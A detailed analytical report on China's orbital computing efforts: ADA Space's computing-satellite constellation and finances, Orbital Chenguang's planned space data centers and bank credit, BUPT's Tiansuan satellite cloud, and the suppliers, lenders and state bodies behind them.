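More efficient chips would reduce the power needed. Nvidia's DGX B200 does about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the DGX H100, announced two years earlier. If chips kept improving at that rate for ten years, 2,500 P would take only about 50 kilowatts. A training satellite of that size seems plausible in the mid-2030s, but much less plausible in time for the test that ADA Space wants to complete before 2030.

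ADA Space's progress so far seems to have come mostly from using more electricity, so it is a weak guide to future gains. Libra's rated computing power is 43 times that of the best satellites in Group 01. If those satellites each draw about 225 watts and Libra draws about 10 kilowatts, as their likely hardware suggests, Libra also uses about 44 times as much electricity. The most powerful computer in ADA Space's outline of future models would reach about 100 P, a twenty-fifth of what a training satellite needs.

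The split between the two types also means that ADA Space could meet its 2030 satellite target and still have very little of the planned computing power. With 950 inference satellites at 42 P each, it would have about 40,000 P, less than 4 percent of the final total of 1.1 million P. That total equals about 122,000 of the chips in a DGX B200, and some single data centers on the ground already have more.

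### From city models to satellites

Lu Chuan, who worked at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China from 2006 to 2021, founded ADA Space in Chengdu in 2018. The company launched its first AI satellite that December, but for the next five years it made its money mainly by selling three-dimensional city models, built from satellite pictures, for urban management and tourism. ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) describes it in that period as essentially a company for renderings from space.

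ADA Space began moving to computing satellites in 2023 and launched two in September 2024 to test large AI models. China in Space writes that a model was trained in orbit during that mission, which would put ADA Space well ahead of the American company Starcloud. But the news headlines it cites mention only "tests" of large models, which is weak evidence of training.

The company assembles satellites in Chengdu, tests them in Jiaxing, and prints metal structures for them in Chongzhou. Its newest center, in Taizhou, opened in February 2026. Its accounts show how recently satellites became its main business:

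| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (million yuan) | 508 | 553 | 703 | 226 |
| Share from satellites and related services | 0.6% | 16% | 37% | 58% |
| Net loss (million yuan) | 139 | 177 | 256 | 151 |

Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 6.3 percent lower than a year earlier. Share awards, which cost the company no cash, accounted for 71 million yuan of its loss.

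Thin margins are a more lasting problem. In 2025 ADA Space's gross profit on computing satellites was 7.6 percent of their price, partly because one project cost more than the customer had agreed to pay. At that margin, a satellite sold for 30.5 million yuan, the average in its order book, would earn a gross profit of about 2.3 million yuan. Sixty satellites, the number the company plans to produce in 2028, would earn about 140 million. The company spent 109 million on research in the first half of 2026.

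ADA Space needed three attempts to list in Hong Kong. Its first application lapsed after six months, and it applied again in August 2025, according to Taibo Network's *Guoxing Aerospace's IPO prospectus update* (2025). When it listed, it sold its shares at the bottom of the price range, AsiaOne reports, and they closed 3.5 percent lower on the first day of trading.

The company received about HK$652 million after costs, according to 证券日报's *国星宇航登陆港交所主板* (2026). It plans to spend 35.6 percent on research and 24.4 percent on a new center in Shenzhen, with the latter share covering about a quarter of the center's cost. The whole sum would buy about 19 satellites at the average price in the company's order book.

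All 2,800 satellites would cost about 85 billion yuan at that price, nearly seven times ADA Space's market value on its first day of trading. The training satellites would surely cost far more than the average. The company raised 3.55 billion yuan in April 2026 from investors, many of them local governments, and has a 5 billion yuan credit line from the Bank of China, according to China in Space. Together, the investment and the credit line would pay for about 280 satellites.

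### Who pays for the satellites

ADA Space doesn't have to pay for the whole constellation itself, because it sells satellites to customers and still counts them as part of Star Compute. The first twelve seem to have been financed this way. In 2025 a state-owned company in Sichuan acquired ten computing satellites through leasing firms, which paid ADA Space and rent them to the company. A state research institute in Zhejiang, evidently Zhejiang Lab, ordered two more.

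The Sichuan company accounted for 120 million yuan of ADA Space's revenue that year, or about 12 million per satellite. It also seems to be one of ADA Space's landlords, and ADA Space paid it 44 million yuan for leased property in the same year. That makes the sale weaker evidence of demand than an order from a customer with no other ties to ADA Space.

The joint mission with Zhejiang Lab brought in about 54 million yuan in 2025. ADA Space earned much less that year from satellite naming and branding, which it reports together with satellite parts and educational models. The whole group brought in 32 million yuan, less than 5 percent of revenue, but its gross margin was 57 percent, so selling names may be profitable despite bringing in little revenue.

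Some partnerships involve more than naming a satellite. Taibo Network reports that at the October 2025 conference in Tai'an, Lianlu Intelligent agreed to cooperate on a constellation for transport, and Hongda Satellite on another. Neither company's name is on any of the eight satellites launched a year later.

These customers are mostly buying satellites, but in the long term ADA Space plans to rent out computing power, as cloud companies do. China Daily lists self-driving vehicles, drones and robots as the intended users, and 每日经济新闻 reports that ADA Space wants to serve hundreds of millions of AI agents. If 100 million agents used the planned 100,000 P for inference at the same time, each would get 1 TOPS, a small fraction of what the AI processor in a good phone can do. If only one in a hundred needed it at any moment, each active agent would get 100 TOPS, enough to be useful.

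Owners of other satellites are more likely early customers, since their satellites could send data to a computing satellite instead of carrying a large computer. 凤凰网科技 writes that ADA Space already earns money from processing data in orbit but has only just begun to offer computing to other companies' satellites. Nobody knows how many satellite owners would pay for it regularly. Tencent Cloud and the AI company SenseTime signed agreements with ADA Space in the summer of 2026, and SenseTime ordered two satellites. The order is a better sign of demand than the agreements, but it is for hardware rather than computing services.

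For now, ADA Space depends on a few large customers, many of them state-owned. Five customers provided 91 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and the company takes an average of 611 days to collect what it is owed. Only 7.1 percent of its satellite customers ordered again. ADA Space says this is because customers now buy several satellites in one project and so have no reason to order every year. That is reasonable, but it means the company has to keep finding new customers.

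### The schedule so far

ADA Space makes a credible case that it can build satellites faster. It has designed a flat satellite that stacks inside a rocket, and it says development and production take about four months. Its printing plant makes structures in days rather than weeks. The company also has a reason to expand, because orders rose from 37 satellites in the spring of 2026 to 114 in October.

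But the printing plant is designed to make about 200 sets of parts a year, and building 25 satellites a month would require 300. Because each satellite takes four months to build, the company would also have about 100 under construction at any time. 凤凰网科技 estimates that ADA Space will finish delivering its current 114 orders at the end of 2028 at the earliest, and expects the company to compete for launches with two Chinese internet constellations that are each planned to have more than 10,000 satellites.

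The company has kept its near-term promises fairly well, partly because they were modest or vague. It announced Star Compute in November 2024 and launched Group 01 six months later. In March 2026 it booked a launch for eight satellites that year, and all eight flew in October. In May, chief executive Wang Lei said Group 02 would launch "at an appropriate time in 2026", according to Taibo Network's *WGDC2026* (2026). He also promised that people would soon see Group 02 deployed on a large scale, which overstated the size of a group of eight satellites.

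Outside forecasts were less accurate. Early in 2026, China in Space expected Groups 02 and 03 to expand the constellation from 12 satellites to 36 within the year. The constellation had 20 in early December, and launching the five finished Group 03 satellites before New Year would bring it only to 25. ADA Space also lost two experimental satellites in January, when a new rocket failed on its first flight. The two had cost only about 8.4 million yuan in total, and neither was among the eight planned for October.

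ADA Space has become more cautious about the final number. An earlier share offering document, quoted by China in Space, describes a network "consisting of 2,800 AI computing satellites". By 2026 the company was telling investors that the network would grow without depending on a fixed number of satellites, and that its orbital rights would support up to 2,800. In public announcements, it still gives 2,800 as the plan.

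The NDRC's approval requires ADA Space to finish all 60 satellites within 30 months of starting production, or by about the autumn of 2027. If the 20 in orbit and the five finished in November count toward the 60, it has to build 35 more in roughly a year. Its production plan of about three satellites a month allows for that.

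## Two other Chinese projects: Orbital Chenguang's giant data centers and a university's computing cloud

Orbital Chenguang, a Beijing startup founded in December 2024, wants to build data centers in orbit as large as the biggest on Earth, but so far it has one test satellite. Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT) already lets outside researchers run programs on the small satellites of its Tiansuan constellation, though it doesn't aim to build anything on that scale.

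### Sixteen data centers

The Beijing Astro-future Institute of Space Technology set up Orbital Chenguang to carry out its plans and still controls the company. Zhang Shancong heads both. The institute wants 16 data centers in a dawn-dusk orbit 700 to 800 kilometers up, with an estimated total power of 16 gigawatts, according to *Beijing institute plans to build space data centers* (Yang and Wang, 2025). Each would use about one gigawatt and hold around a million processor cards, according to 上海证券报's *太空算力真火，创企3个月融资已3轮*. That is about a kilowatt per card, which is realistic for current AI chips and the equipment around them.

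One gigawatt is more than 8,000 times what the International Space Station's main solar arrays can generate. By Turyshev's ratio, the 16 data centers would need radiators and 90 square kilometers of solar panels, about one and a half times the area of Manhattan.

The institute plans to assemble the data centers in orbit by docking modules. *Beijing Institute to Build China's First Space Computing Center* (Tang, 2025) describes the test satellite Chenguang-1 as the standard module. Chenguang-1 has a maximum power of 6 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt data center would take about 167,000 of them. Assembling it between 2031 and 2035 would mean docking more than 90 a day, so the real modules will have to be far larger.

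| Period | Planned work | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2027 | Test power and cooling technology, build a first constellation | 200 kilowatts and 1,000 POPS, for processing data from satellites |
| 2028 to 2030 | Develop assembly in orbit, cut costs, build a second constellation | 400,000 PFLOPS, with work for users on Earth |
| 2031 to 2035 | Mass-produce satellites and dock them together | Gigawatt-scale data centers |

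The first target looks modest beside the others. Chenguang-1 can perform 25 POPS with 4-bit numbers, so 40 satellites like it would reach 1,000 POPS and use 240 kilowatts. That is close to the planned 200 kilowatts, so the institute probably set the target in 4-bit operations too. Tang gives the target as 1,000 PFLOPS. If that means 16-bit numbers, it would be much harder to reach, because the same 40 satellites might manage only about 250 PFLOPS.

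Even the easier version will probably be late. The institute had one satellite in orbit in early December 2026 and plans to speed up work on a second-generation test satellite in 2027, according to 新京报's *北京太空数据中心建设取得重大阶段性进展* (2026). Dozens more are unlikely to follow before the end of 2027.

The target for 2030 is 400,000 PFLOPS, 400 times the first target. At the efficiency of Nvidia's DGX B200, that would take about 80 megawatts, if the institute is counting 8-bit operations. Tang equates the 2030 target with the capacity of all China's ground data centers in late 2025, but that comparison is already becoming outdated. Beijing Daily's *京研“算力上天”技术启动验证* (2026) reports that Beijing alone had 82,000 PFLOPS by mid-2026. Guangdong province is aiming for more than a million PFLOPS, in 16-bit numbers, by 2028.

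### The 57.7 billion yuan in bank credit

In April 2026 Orbital Chenguang announced that it had sold shares to a group of investment firms and that 12 banks had offered it credit totaling 57.7 billion yuan, or about 8.4 billion dollars. 上海证券报 reports that the credit was a mixture of strategic credit agreements and letters of intent. Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) described the sum as "financing commitments", while the headline of China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed* suggests that the money had already been provided.

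A credit line sets out how much a bank may be willing to lend. The company gets nothing until it applies for a particular loan and the bank approves the purpose and the collateral. The company then has to repay the loan with interest. A letter of intent is a weaker commitment, because the bank can usually back out without penalty.

TechRepublic's *China Startup Secures $8.4B in Credit Lines for Orbital Data Center Push* (2026) calls the credit a strong vote of confidence, though it notes that the money is not immediately available to spend. 反熵 reports that Shunho, a listed paper and packaging company that owns part of Orbital Chenguang, warned its investors that the banks had expressed only a preliminary intention to lend, and that any actual loans were a long way off and very uncertain. Shunho had good reason to be careful, since investors might otherwise have bought its stock believing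 that the banks had already lent the money.

This kind of credit can be slow to turn into loans. In September 2026 two state-owned banks agreed to provide 10 billion yuan of credit for another project, 太空之弦 ("String of Space"), a planned constellation of more than 1,000 computing satellites. The first installment is 1 billion yuan, according to 第一财经's *两大银行百亿元“陪跑”* (2026). If Orbital Chenguang's banks also started with a tenth, the company could borrow 5.8 billion yuan at first.

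Borrowing all 57.7 billion yuan at 3 percent would cost about 1.7 billion yuan a year in interest, more than twice ADA Space's 2025 revenue, and Orbital Chenguang doesn't make a profit yet. The sum is also small for what the company wants to build. A rocket designer quoted by 第一财经 puts the price of a Chinese launch at around 40,000 yuan per kilogram. At that price, the full 57.7 billion would lift about 1,400 tons and leave nothing to pay for the data center itself. If a data center generates 37 watts per kilogram, as NSDPI assumes, 1,400 tons is 5 percent of its mass.

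The money Orbital Chenguang can spend comes mainly from selling shares. It sold shares four times between April and September 2026, and the buyers included Beijing city funds in May and a Baidu fund in June. It has disclosed hardly any of the amounts. China in Space reports that the institute had earlier received at least 140 million yuan from Lenovo and the city.

The company's registered capital was only about 10 million yuan after the June round, according to 金融界's *百度旗下基金等入股太空算力公司轨道辰光* (2026). Comparing that figure with 57.7 billion makes the company seem misleadingly small, because registered capital counts shares at face value and investors in a startup usually pay many times that. Registered capital rose by 477,000 yuan in the round, so the new investors probably own just under 5 percent of the company.

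### Chenguang-1

In November 2025 the institute expected to launch Chenguang-1 around the end of the year. In June 2026 上海证券报 reported that the satellite was finished and due to fly in the first half of the year. A Lijian-1 rocket launched it from Jiuquan on 24 July with four other satellites, according to *China Launches Three Test Satellites for Space-Based AI Computing* (Hu and Song, 2026). A delay of about seven months is ordinary for a first satellite, but it used up a fifth of the plan's three-year first phase.

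On 27 November, Zhang said that the satellite had passed its tests in orbit and was running stably, and he gave several figures for its design. The institute is the only source for these figures, but they are more detailed than what ADA Space has published about Libra.

Chenguang-1 distributes its power at 270 volts, which Zhang says is the highest voltage of any spacecraft in orbit. Many small satellites use 28 volts. At that voltage, 6 kilowatts needs 214 amperes, compared with 22 amperes at 270 volts. The heat lost in a cable rises with the square of the current, so the same cable would lose about 93 times less at 270 volts. A large data center could hardly work at low voltage because its cables would be too heavy. High voltages can cause sparks in the thin charged gas that surrounds a satellite in low orbit, so Chenguang-1's four months without a reported failure is a useful result.

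The solar array is also unusual because it concentrates sunlight onto its cells. This lets it use a smaller area of expensive cells than an ordinary array, but it has to point at the Sun more accurately.

Zhang says the graphene radiator can shed 500 watts per square meter, about two and a half times as much as the space station's. Chenguang-1 would need 12 square meters to shed 6 kilowatts. A panel that radiates from one face would shed 500 watts per square meter at about 41 °C, which is a plausible temperature for a computer's cooling system. If both faces radiate, 500 watts is rather low for a panel that warm.

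The satellite weighs about 400 kilograms, so it has 15 watts of power per kilogram, less than half of what NSDPI assumes for an orbital data center. At the satellite's ratio, a one-gigawatt data center would weigh about 67,000 tons. Later designs should do better, because a first test satellite carries a lot of equipment that a larger one would not need more of, but they need to improve considerably.

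反熵 pointed out in September that reports gave Chenguang-1's computing power as 25 PFLOPS without stating the precision. Beijing Youth Daily's *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线运行* (2026) gives it as 25,000 TOPS with 4-bit whole numbers. With 8-bit numbers the satellite would probably do about half as much, 12.5 POPS. Libra's nominal 32 POPS is about two and a half times that, though the two published figures look close.

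Even 25 P is very little by a city's standards. Beijing Daily reports that Beijing added 22,000 P of AI computing on the ground in the first half of 2026. That is equivalent to about five Chenguang-1s a day, or more if Beijing's figure uses a higher numerical precision than the satellite's.

The satellite has run four specialized models and two general ones for outside users, including China Mobile's research institute. 新京报 reports that it has also done some training, but does not give the size of the models or the length of the runs, so this training can't be compared with Libra's 45 minutes.

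### Running a program on BUPT's satellites

BUPT began the Tiansuan constellation in 2021. It has since deployed 16 satellites and seven ground stations and supported tests by more than 60 institutions, according to Xinhua's *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026). Fewer than 16 of the satellites are probably still in orbit. The first, Beiyou-1, which had the volume of twelve 10-centimeter cubes, launched in January 2023 and fell back into the atmosphere two years later, according to nanosats.eu's *Beiyou-1 Spacecraft*.

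Xinhua calls Tiansuan the world's first space computing constellation, but Fan and Deng give that title to the twelve satellites of May 2025. Tiansuan started earlier, but its satellites went up over several years, while the twelve went up together.

On 30 August 2026 BUPT announced that its "space computing cloud" had begun regular service on these satellites. A cloud, in this sense, is a pool of computers that people can use without owning or operating them. BUPT's version automates work that engineers used to do separately for each experiment:

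1. A user submits a task, such as a program that analyzes images.
2. Scheduling software assigns it to a satellite, and a ground station sends up whatever the satellite does not already have.
3. The satellite runs the program, and the user can monitor its progress.
4. The satellite sends the result to a ground station, which passes it on to the user.

This is hard because engineers traditionally write a satellite's software for its particular hardware and settle its tasks before launch. BUPT uses containers, a standard method in ground data centers. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, so the program can move between different computers without changes. The university's second satellite, Beiyou-2, tested replacing containers in orbit and updating AI models by sending only the changed parts, according to 反熵.

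If a partial update changed only 1 percent of Qwen3-32B's parameters, sending the new values up by radio would take about 26 seconds instead of 43 minutes.

The cloud has completed hundreds of runs for more than 100 users, according to Global Times' *World’s first space-based computing cloud enters routine on-orbit service* (2026). That is only a few runs per user, so researchers are evidently using it for experiments. Xinhua also describes the service as experimental.

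BUPT says that the cloud's coverage has passed 10 percent but doesn't define coverage. It may mean the share of the Earth's surface that has at least one of the satellites in view at any moment. A satellite at an altitude of 500 kilometers is at least 10 degrees above the horizon for about 1.5 percent of the Earth's surface, so seven well-spaced satellites would be enough to reach 10 percent. By that definition, a typical place would have no satellite in view for more than 21 hours a day.

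This fits badly with real-time response and global coverage, the advantages that both news reports give for computing in space. A fire alert could wait hours for a satellite to pass. China Daily's *AI heads to space as orbital computing gathers momentum* (2026) reports that Deepak Sachdeva, introduced as the US Air Force's chief information officer, raised the same worry about orbital computing in general at a Silicon Valley conference in September. If the answer arrives the next day, he asked, "then what's the point of it?" For BUPT's users, who are mostly testing software, a day's wait may be acceptable. The university has not said how long they usually wait.

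### Ten tokens per joule

BUPT also reports that the cloud runs large models at 10 tokens per joule on Chinese-made hardware. A joule is one watt of power used for one second, so a computer drawing one kilowatt would process 10,000 tokens per second at that efficiency. A reply of 300 tokens, or about 225 English words, would take 30 joules, the energy a 10-watt light bulb uses in three seconds.

This figure is hard to judge without the size of the model, and Global Times names neither the model nor the chip. A model ten times larger needs roughly ten times the energy per token, unless it is designed to use only some of its parameters for each token.

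As a rough comparison, ground servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips have produced somewhat more than 20,000 tokens a second in the industry benchmark MLPerf, running Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. At 10 kilowatts, that is about 2 tokens per joule. The table scales this result to other model sizes. It probably overstates the server's efficiency for the smallest models, because efficiency rarely rises in full proportion as models shrink.

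| Parameters in the model | Ground server, estimated tokens per joule | Compared with BUPT's 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 230 | 23 times as efficient |
| 1.5 billion | 90 | 9 times as efficient |
| 8 billion | 18 | Nearly twice as efficient |
| 14 billion | 10 | The same |
| 32 billion | 4 | Less than half as efficient |

If BUPT used a model with 14 billion parameters or more, its satellite matched or beat a widely used ground server, which would be remarkable for a small spacecraft. It seems more likely that BUPT used a much smaller model. Ground servers are efficient partly because they answer many people at once. The chip reads the model's parameters from memory for each step, and with 100 conversations running together, one reading produces 100 tokens. A service with only hundreds of runs in total would rarely have two users at once, although BUPT could have tested it with a batch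 of artificial requests. The university may also have counted the tokens in the question, which a model can process together and therefore more efficiently than the tokens it writes.

Efficiency matters more in orbit than on the ground because each extra watt requires larger solar panels and radiators. BUPT could make its result useful to others by publishing the model's name, the number of simultaneous requests, and whether the energy figure covers the whole computer or only the chip.

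### Users, money and aims

Since late November Orbital Chenguang's institute has offered a service similar to BUPT's cloud, opening Chenguang-1 to universities, research institutes and companies that want to test models or equipment in orbit. Cai Yongxiang, an official at Beijing's science and technology commission, counts two such platforms in the city, with ten models tested and more than 100 users in total, Beijing Youth Daily reports. The other platform is presumably BUPT's, which already had more than 100 users in August. In that case Chenguang-1, which had only just opened, has added few users so far.

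Neither project has reported any income from these services. Investors are paying for Orbital Chenguang in the hope of large profits later, and BUPT's cloud presumably runs on research funding. The university says the cloud's long-term value is in helping the space industry move from delivering hardware to services, but neither Xinhua nor Global Times mentions a price.

Investors have been more enthusiastic than customers. Shunho's shares rose so sharply in the three trading days to 30 November that the company had to issue a warning, *关于股票交易异常波动的公告* (2026). The shares traded at 167 times annual earnings, compared with 21 times for the paper industry. In the notice, Shunho says that it is only an investor in Orbital Chenguang, that the new service depends on how many orders come in, and that reliability, cooling, power and bandwidth are all still unsolved problems for data centers in space.

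For now, both projects mostly serve the first of the two aims, processing data in orbit. BUPT's users have worked on data processing, storage spread across satellites, and trials for 6G mobile networks. Orbital Chenguang's first constellation is also meant to process data from satellites. In November the institute released SUICE, a language model that answers questions about satellite images. Orbital Chenguang plans to provide computing for users on Earth only in its second phase.

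Xinhua's report on BUPT's cloud quotes Yu Guobin, a Chinese space official, on the energy, land and cooling costs of ground-based data centers. Those costs are barely relevant to a university service that has run a few hundred jobs.

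## The companies, banks and state bodies behind China's orbital computing

China's orbital computing projects share suppliers, rockets and types of lender, and some companies supply projects they compete with. A startup leads one project, a state-backed laboratory another and a Beijing institute a third, so it is unclear whether they form a national program.

China's government ended its monopoly on the space industry in 2014, and about 600 commercial space companies have started since then, according to The Wire China's *Who's Who in China's Space Industry* (2026), a directory of the industry's leading figures. The directory describes the private firms as working together with state firms and military-run launch sites.

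Commercial space companies in China can be state-owned, private or a mix of both. The Space Review's *State-owned enterprises and commercial space in China* traces the country's commercial space business to 1990, when a state-owned company launched the AsiaSat-1 communications satellite. Many newer companies have both state and private owners. *China's Space Cowboys* (2025), by the American policy group SCSP, maps 25 leading companies, some private and some with mixed ownership.

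### From chip to customer

| Layer | Main organizations | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | MetaX (AI processors), Unigroup Guowei (satellite components) | A MetaX processor flew on a Zhejiang Lab satellite in July 2026 |
| Computing payloads | Dongfang Tiansuan, Zhejiang Lab, BUPT | Dongfang Tiansuan supplied six payloads to ADA Space |
| Satellites | ADA Space, GalaxySpace, Geespace, China Academy of Space Technology | The carmaker Geely founded Geespace; the academy belongs to the state contractor CASC |
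| Laser terminals | Lanta Intelligent | Subsidiary of the rocket company LandSpace |
| Rockets | CASC, LandSpace, CAS Space | CASC is state-owned, and CAS Space has close ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Ground stations | BUPT's Tiansuan network | Beijing's new innovation center announced the two latest stations |
| Customers | State companies, research institutes, a few technology firms | Some are also suppliers or investors |

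Computing satellites are still a tiny market for chipmakers. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Commercial Space Sector Gains Momentum as Chipmaker Revenue Soars* (2026) reports that Unigroup Guowei earned a little over 100 million yuan from commercial space in the first three quarters of 2026, about 3 percent of its revenue. The company credits the growth in this revenue to launches for Guowang, the national internet constellation. If a constellation with more than 10,000 planned satellites brings in so little, the 22 that ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab have in orbit give a chipmaker hardly any reason to design an AI processor for space. Either companies fly processors made for the ground, as most seem to do now, or somebody else has to pay for the design.

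Dongfang Tiansuan supplies ADA Space and is also starting its own constellation with one of the satellites ADA Space built. If each company pays the other, both can report revenue without a customer outside the industry. Neither has published what it paid.

The rocket companies carry satellites for competing projects. ADA Space has launched satellites with both CASC and LandSpace, and in July 2026 a Lijian-1 from CAS Space apparently carried both Orbital Chenguang's test satellite and Zhejiang Lab's two new ones. In September another Lijian-1 launched Pengcheng Laboratory's satellite and Chaozhisuan-1, which has a four-meter-resolution camera and a computer that identifies objects in its images, according to 反熵.

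Many people in the newer rocket companies come from the state sector or have family there. CAS Space founder Yang Yiqiang used to lead the Long March 11 project, and that rocket's chief designer is the father of Orienspace co-founder Peng Haomin. LandSpace's founder, Zhang Changwu, came instead from banking, at HSBC and Santander. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Curcio (2025) describes this movement of staff as a large change. The state groups and the Chinese Academy of Sciences employ tens of thousands of capable engineers, who for a long time had nowhere else to work.

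Launch sites give the state more direct control. LandSpace has its own pad, but it is inside the Jiuquan launch center. China's first commercial launch site, in Hainan, belongs to a state-owned company.

BUPT's Tiansuan network added ground stations in Beijing and Hefei in June 2026 to those it had in eastern and southern China. Extra stations inside one country help less than the same number spread around the world, because a satellite in low orbit spends most of the day over other countries and the oceans. *Orbital geopolitics*, by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that China's lack of control over ground networks abroad is one of the arguments for a backbone of links in space. The same argument applies to computing satellites, because with working laser links a satellite over Brazil could pass its result to one over China.

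Customers are the weakest part of the industry. In Yicai Global's *Are Orbiting AI Data Centers China's Next Commercial Space Opportunity?*, an executive expects more customers to come from the Middle East and Southeast Asia, but says companies first have to settle how to process and return data under different countries' rules. For example, a Gulf government might not want a Chinese satellite to analyze pictures of its ports, or might insist that the results go straight to a station on its own territory.

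A Chinese computing scientist told Global Times that China is in the top tier worldwide for engineering tests, the completeness of its industrial chain and exploring applications (*Space-based computing could help equalize global access to computing power*, 2026). The claim about the industrial chain is well supported, since China has at least one supplier for every layer. The main doubt is about the AI processors, because Dongfang Tiansuan and ADA Space have not named theirs.

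### The smaller projects

Several of the smaller projects use the name *Tiansuan* (天算), roughly "computing in the sky", but this is not evidence that they have the same owner. At least five organizations or projects use the name: BUPT's constellation, Dongfang Tiansuan, Zhongke Tiansuan, Shanghai Xingshu Tiansuan Space Technology, and Beijing Tiansuan Xinglian Technology.

| Project | Leading organization | Stated aim |
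|---|---|---|
| Mingzhu ("Pearl") | Dongfang Tiansuan, Shanghai | A constellation of its own, with Xingshidai-44 as the pilot |
| Xingshu | Shanghai Xingshu Tiansuan Space Technology | A network that processes data collected in orbit |
| 太空之弦 ("String of Space") | A bank-backed venture | More than 1,000 computing satellites |
| 10,000-GPU plan | Zhongke Tiansuan | 10,000 Chinese-made GPUs in orbit by 2030 |
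| Gigawatt infrastructure | CASC | Gigawatt-scale computing in space, in its plans for 2026 to 2030 |

Zhongke Tiansuan's plan is the easiest to check because it gives a number of chips, 10,000 GPUs (the processors that run most AI models). Each would use about a kilowatt, including the equipment around it, so together they would need about 10 megawatts. By Turyshev's ratio, that would require 56,400 square meters of solar panels, about the area of eight football pitches. Chenguang-1 carries eight processor cards, so the plan would take 1,250 satellites like it.

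The fleet's computing power would still be modest compared with capacity on the ground. If each GPU performs 1 quadrillion operations per second (1 P), the whole fleet would have 10,000 P, less than half of what the city of Beijing added in the first half of 2026.

Shanghai has two of these projects, Xingshu and Dongfang Tiansuan. In *China targets new space-based computing network to process data born in orbit*, Ling (2026) reported in July on Xingshu, in connection with Fudan University and the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Shanghai's annual AI fair. Like most Chinese projects so far, Xingshu concentrates on data from satellites. Dongfang Tiansuan is further along and already has computers in orbit. Xingshu's network could use the computers Dongfang Tiansuan makes, but neither project has announced a partnership.

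Companies from other industries keep entering the field. Dreame, known mainly for robot vacuum cleaners, appears in an account of the competition between China and the United States by the Shanghai outlet City News Service.

### Banks and investors

Banks have offered three of the projects 72.7 billion yuan in credit: 57.7 billion to Orbital Chenguang, 10 billion to String of Space and 5 billion to ADA Space. At the average price in ADA Space's order book, the credit would pay for about 2,400 satellites, half the 4,800 that ADA Space, Zhejiang Lab and String of Space together plan.

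But most of this money has not yet been received, and investors' known payments for shares are much smaller. ADA Space's two share sales in 2026 raised about 4.1 billion yuan.

The 10 billion yuan of credit would provide 10 million yuan for each of String of Space's 1,000 satellites. That is a third of the average price in ADA Space's order book, and less than the roughly 12 million yuan that ADA Space earned for each of ten early satellites. The project would need other funding too, unless its satellites are very simple. The first installment of 1 billion yuan would buy about 33 satellites at the average price in ADA Space's order book.

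Semafor treats the banks' credit for Orbital Chenguang as part of a Chinese strategy of putting state capital into private industry. That is reasonable, since the banks are state-owned or linked to the state, and city funds and local governments have bought shares in both Orbital Chenguang and ADA Space. But separate authorities may have decided to fund the two companies. A Beijing fund may want a space industry in Beijing, while investors from other places may want a factory in their own area. ADA Space has facilities in several cities and plans another in Shenzhen, which fits that pattern, although the company has not said that it chose the sites in exchange for investment.

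Subsidies seem to matter less than share purchases. Curcio lists several subsidies for space companies, including a one-time payment of 1 million yuan for reaching a certain size. The payment is about 3 percent of the price of an average ADA Space satellite.

### What the central government has done

The China National Space Administration (CNSA) published an action plan for commercial space in November 2025. The plan has 22 measures and runs to 2027. In it, the agency promises to "incorporate commercial spaceflight into the overall space development plan", as SCSP translates it. The agency set up a commercial space department at about the same time. Before then, no single office in the agency was responsible for commercial space, and a company might have to deal with different authorities over its satellites, radio frequencies and launches.

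The Wire China reports that two former heads of the agency were caught up in the government's anti-corruption campaign. The agency's current head, Shan Zhongde, is also a vice minister of industry and information technology, so he holds senior posts in the two central bodies most involved in orbital computing.

China's national five-year plan, adopted in March 2026, mentions computing as one part of a larger network, which *China is creating an institutional framework for a breakthrough in space computing* describes as a system in space and on the ground that combines communications, navigation, remote sensing and computing. Such a network needs computers on satellites, but not data centers that replace those on Earth. The plan's wording therefore supports projects like Zhejiang Lab's more clearly than Orbital Chenguang's 16 gigawatts.

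The industry ministry has promised to support "forward-looking research" in space computing and to help the industry grow, according to Chinascope's *China Advances “Space Computing” to Support Future AI and Data Needs*, a summary of a People's Daily report. Officials usually use such phrases for technology that is some way from the market. A Space Computing Professional Committee, presented as China's first body for industry-wide cooperation, was formed at the conference where the ministry made the promise.

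A ministry center that supports small and medium-sized companies helps sell ADA Space's services. On 26 March 2026, the center and ADA Space launched Prometheus, a cloud service that offers businesses computing in orbit, according to CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. CAICT, which tests ADA Space's satellites, also belongs to the ministry.

The central government's most concrete decision is the planning agency's approval of 60 of ADA Space's satellites. This approval, which comes with a deadline, is better evidence of central support than any general plan, but it covers only about 2 percent of Star Compute.

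### CASC's gigawatt

The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) makes the Long March rockets and most of China's government spacecraft. Chinese state television reported on 29 January 2026 that CASC would work on data centers in space as part of a five-year plan (Dossett, 2026, *China joins race to develop space-based data centers with 5-year plan*). SpaceNews' *China builds institutional framework for space computing push* reports that CASC is calling for gigawatt-scale infrastructure between 2026 and 2030.

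If CASC means to finish one gigawatt by 2030, the goal is not believable. At the weight NSDPI assumes, the hardware would weigh about 27,000 tons, more than 60 times as much as the International Space Station. Even Orbital Chenguang, an ambitious company, does not plan to reach one gigawatt until after 2030. CASC more likely means to begin the design and test some parts by 2030.

China in Space points out that China's research on solar power stations in orbit could speed up development of a gigawatt orbital data center. Such a station would collect sunlight with enormous panels and beam the energy to Earth. An orbital data center would need similar panels and ways to shed heat, but it would use the electricity on board, so engineers could skip the difficult step of sending power through the atmosphere.

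CASC is state-owned, but the plan is the company's own. It shows that one of the most powerful organizations in China's space sector wants a share of this business. CASC could also end up competing with startups that buy its rockets.

### Beijing, Shanghai, Chengdu and Zhejiang

City and provincial bodies have been more active than the central government. The Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center opened on 29 June 2026 in Haidian, the city's university district. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026) lists six areas of research, starting with chips designed for space. Of the six, private companies have the least reason to spend their own money on these chips, so they are a sensible choice for public support.

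The center also released an open standard for the operating systems of computing satellites. Zhejiang Lab manages its satellites with its own distributed operating system, while BUPT uses containers. A common standard could let customers run the same program on either network, but it will be of little use unless large projects outside Beijing adopt it.

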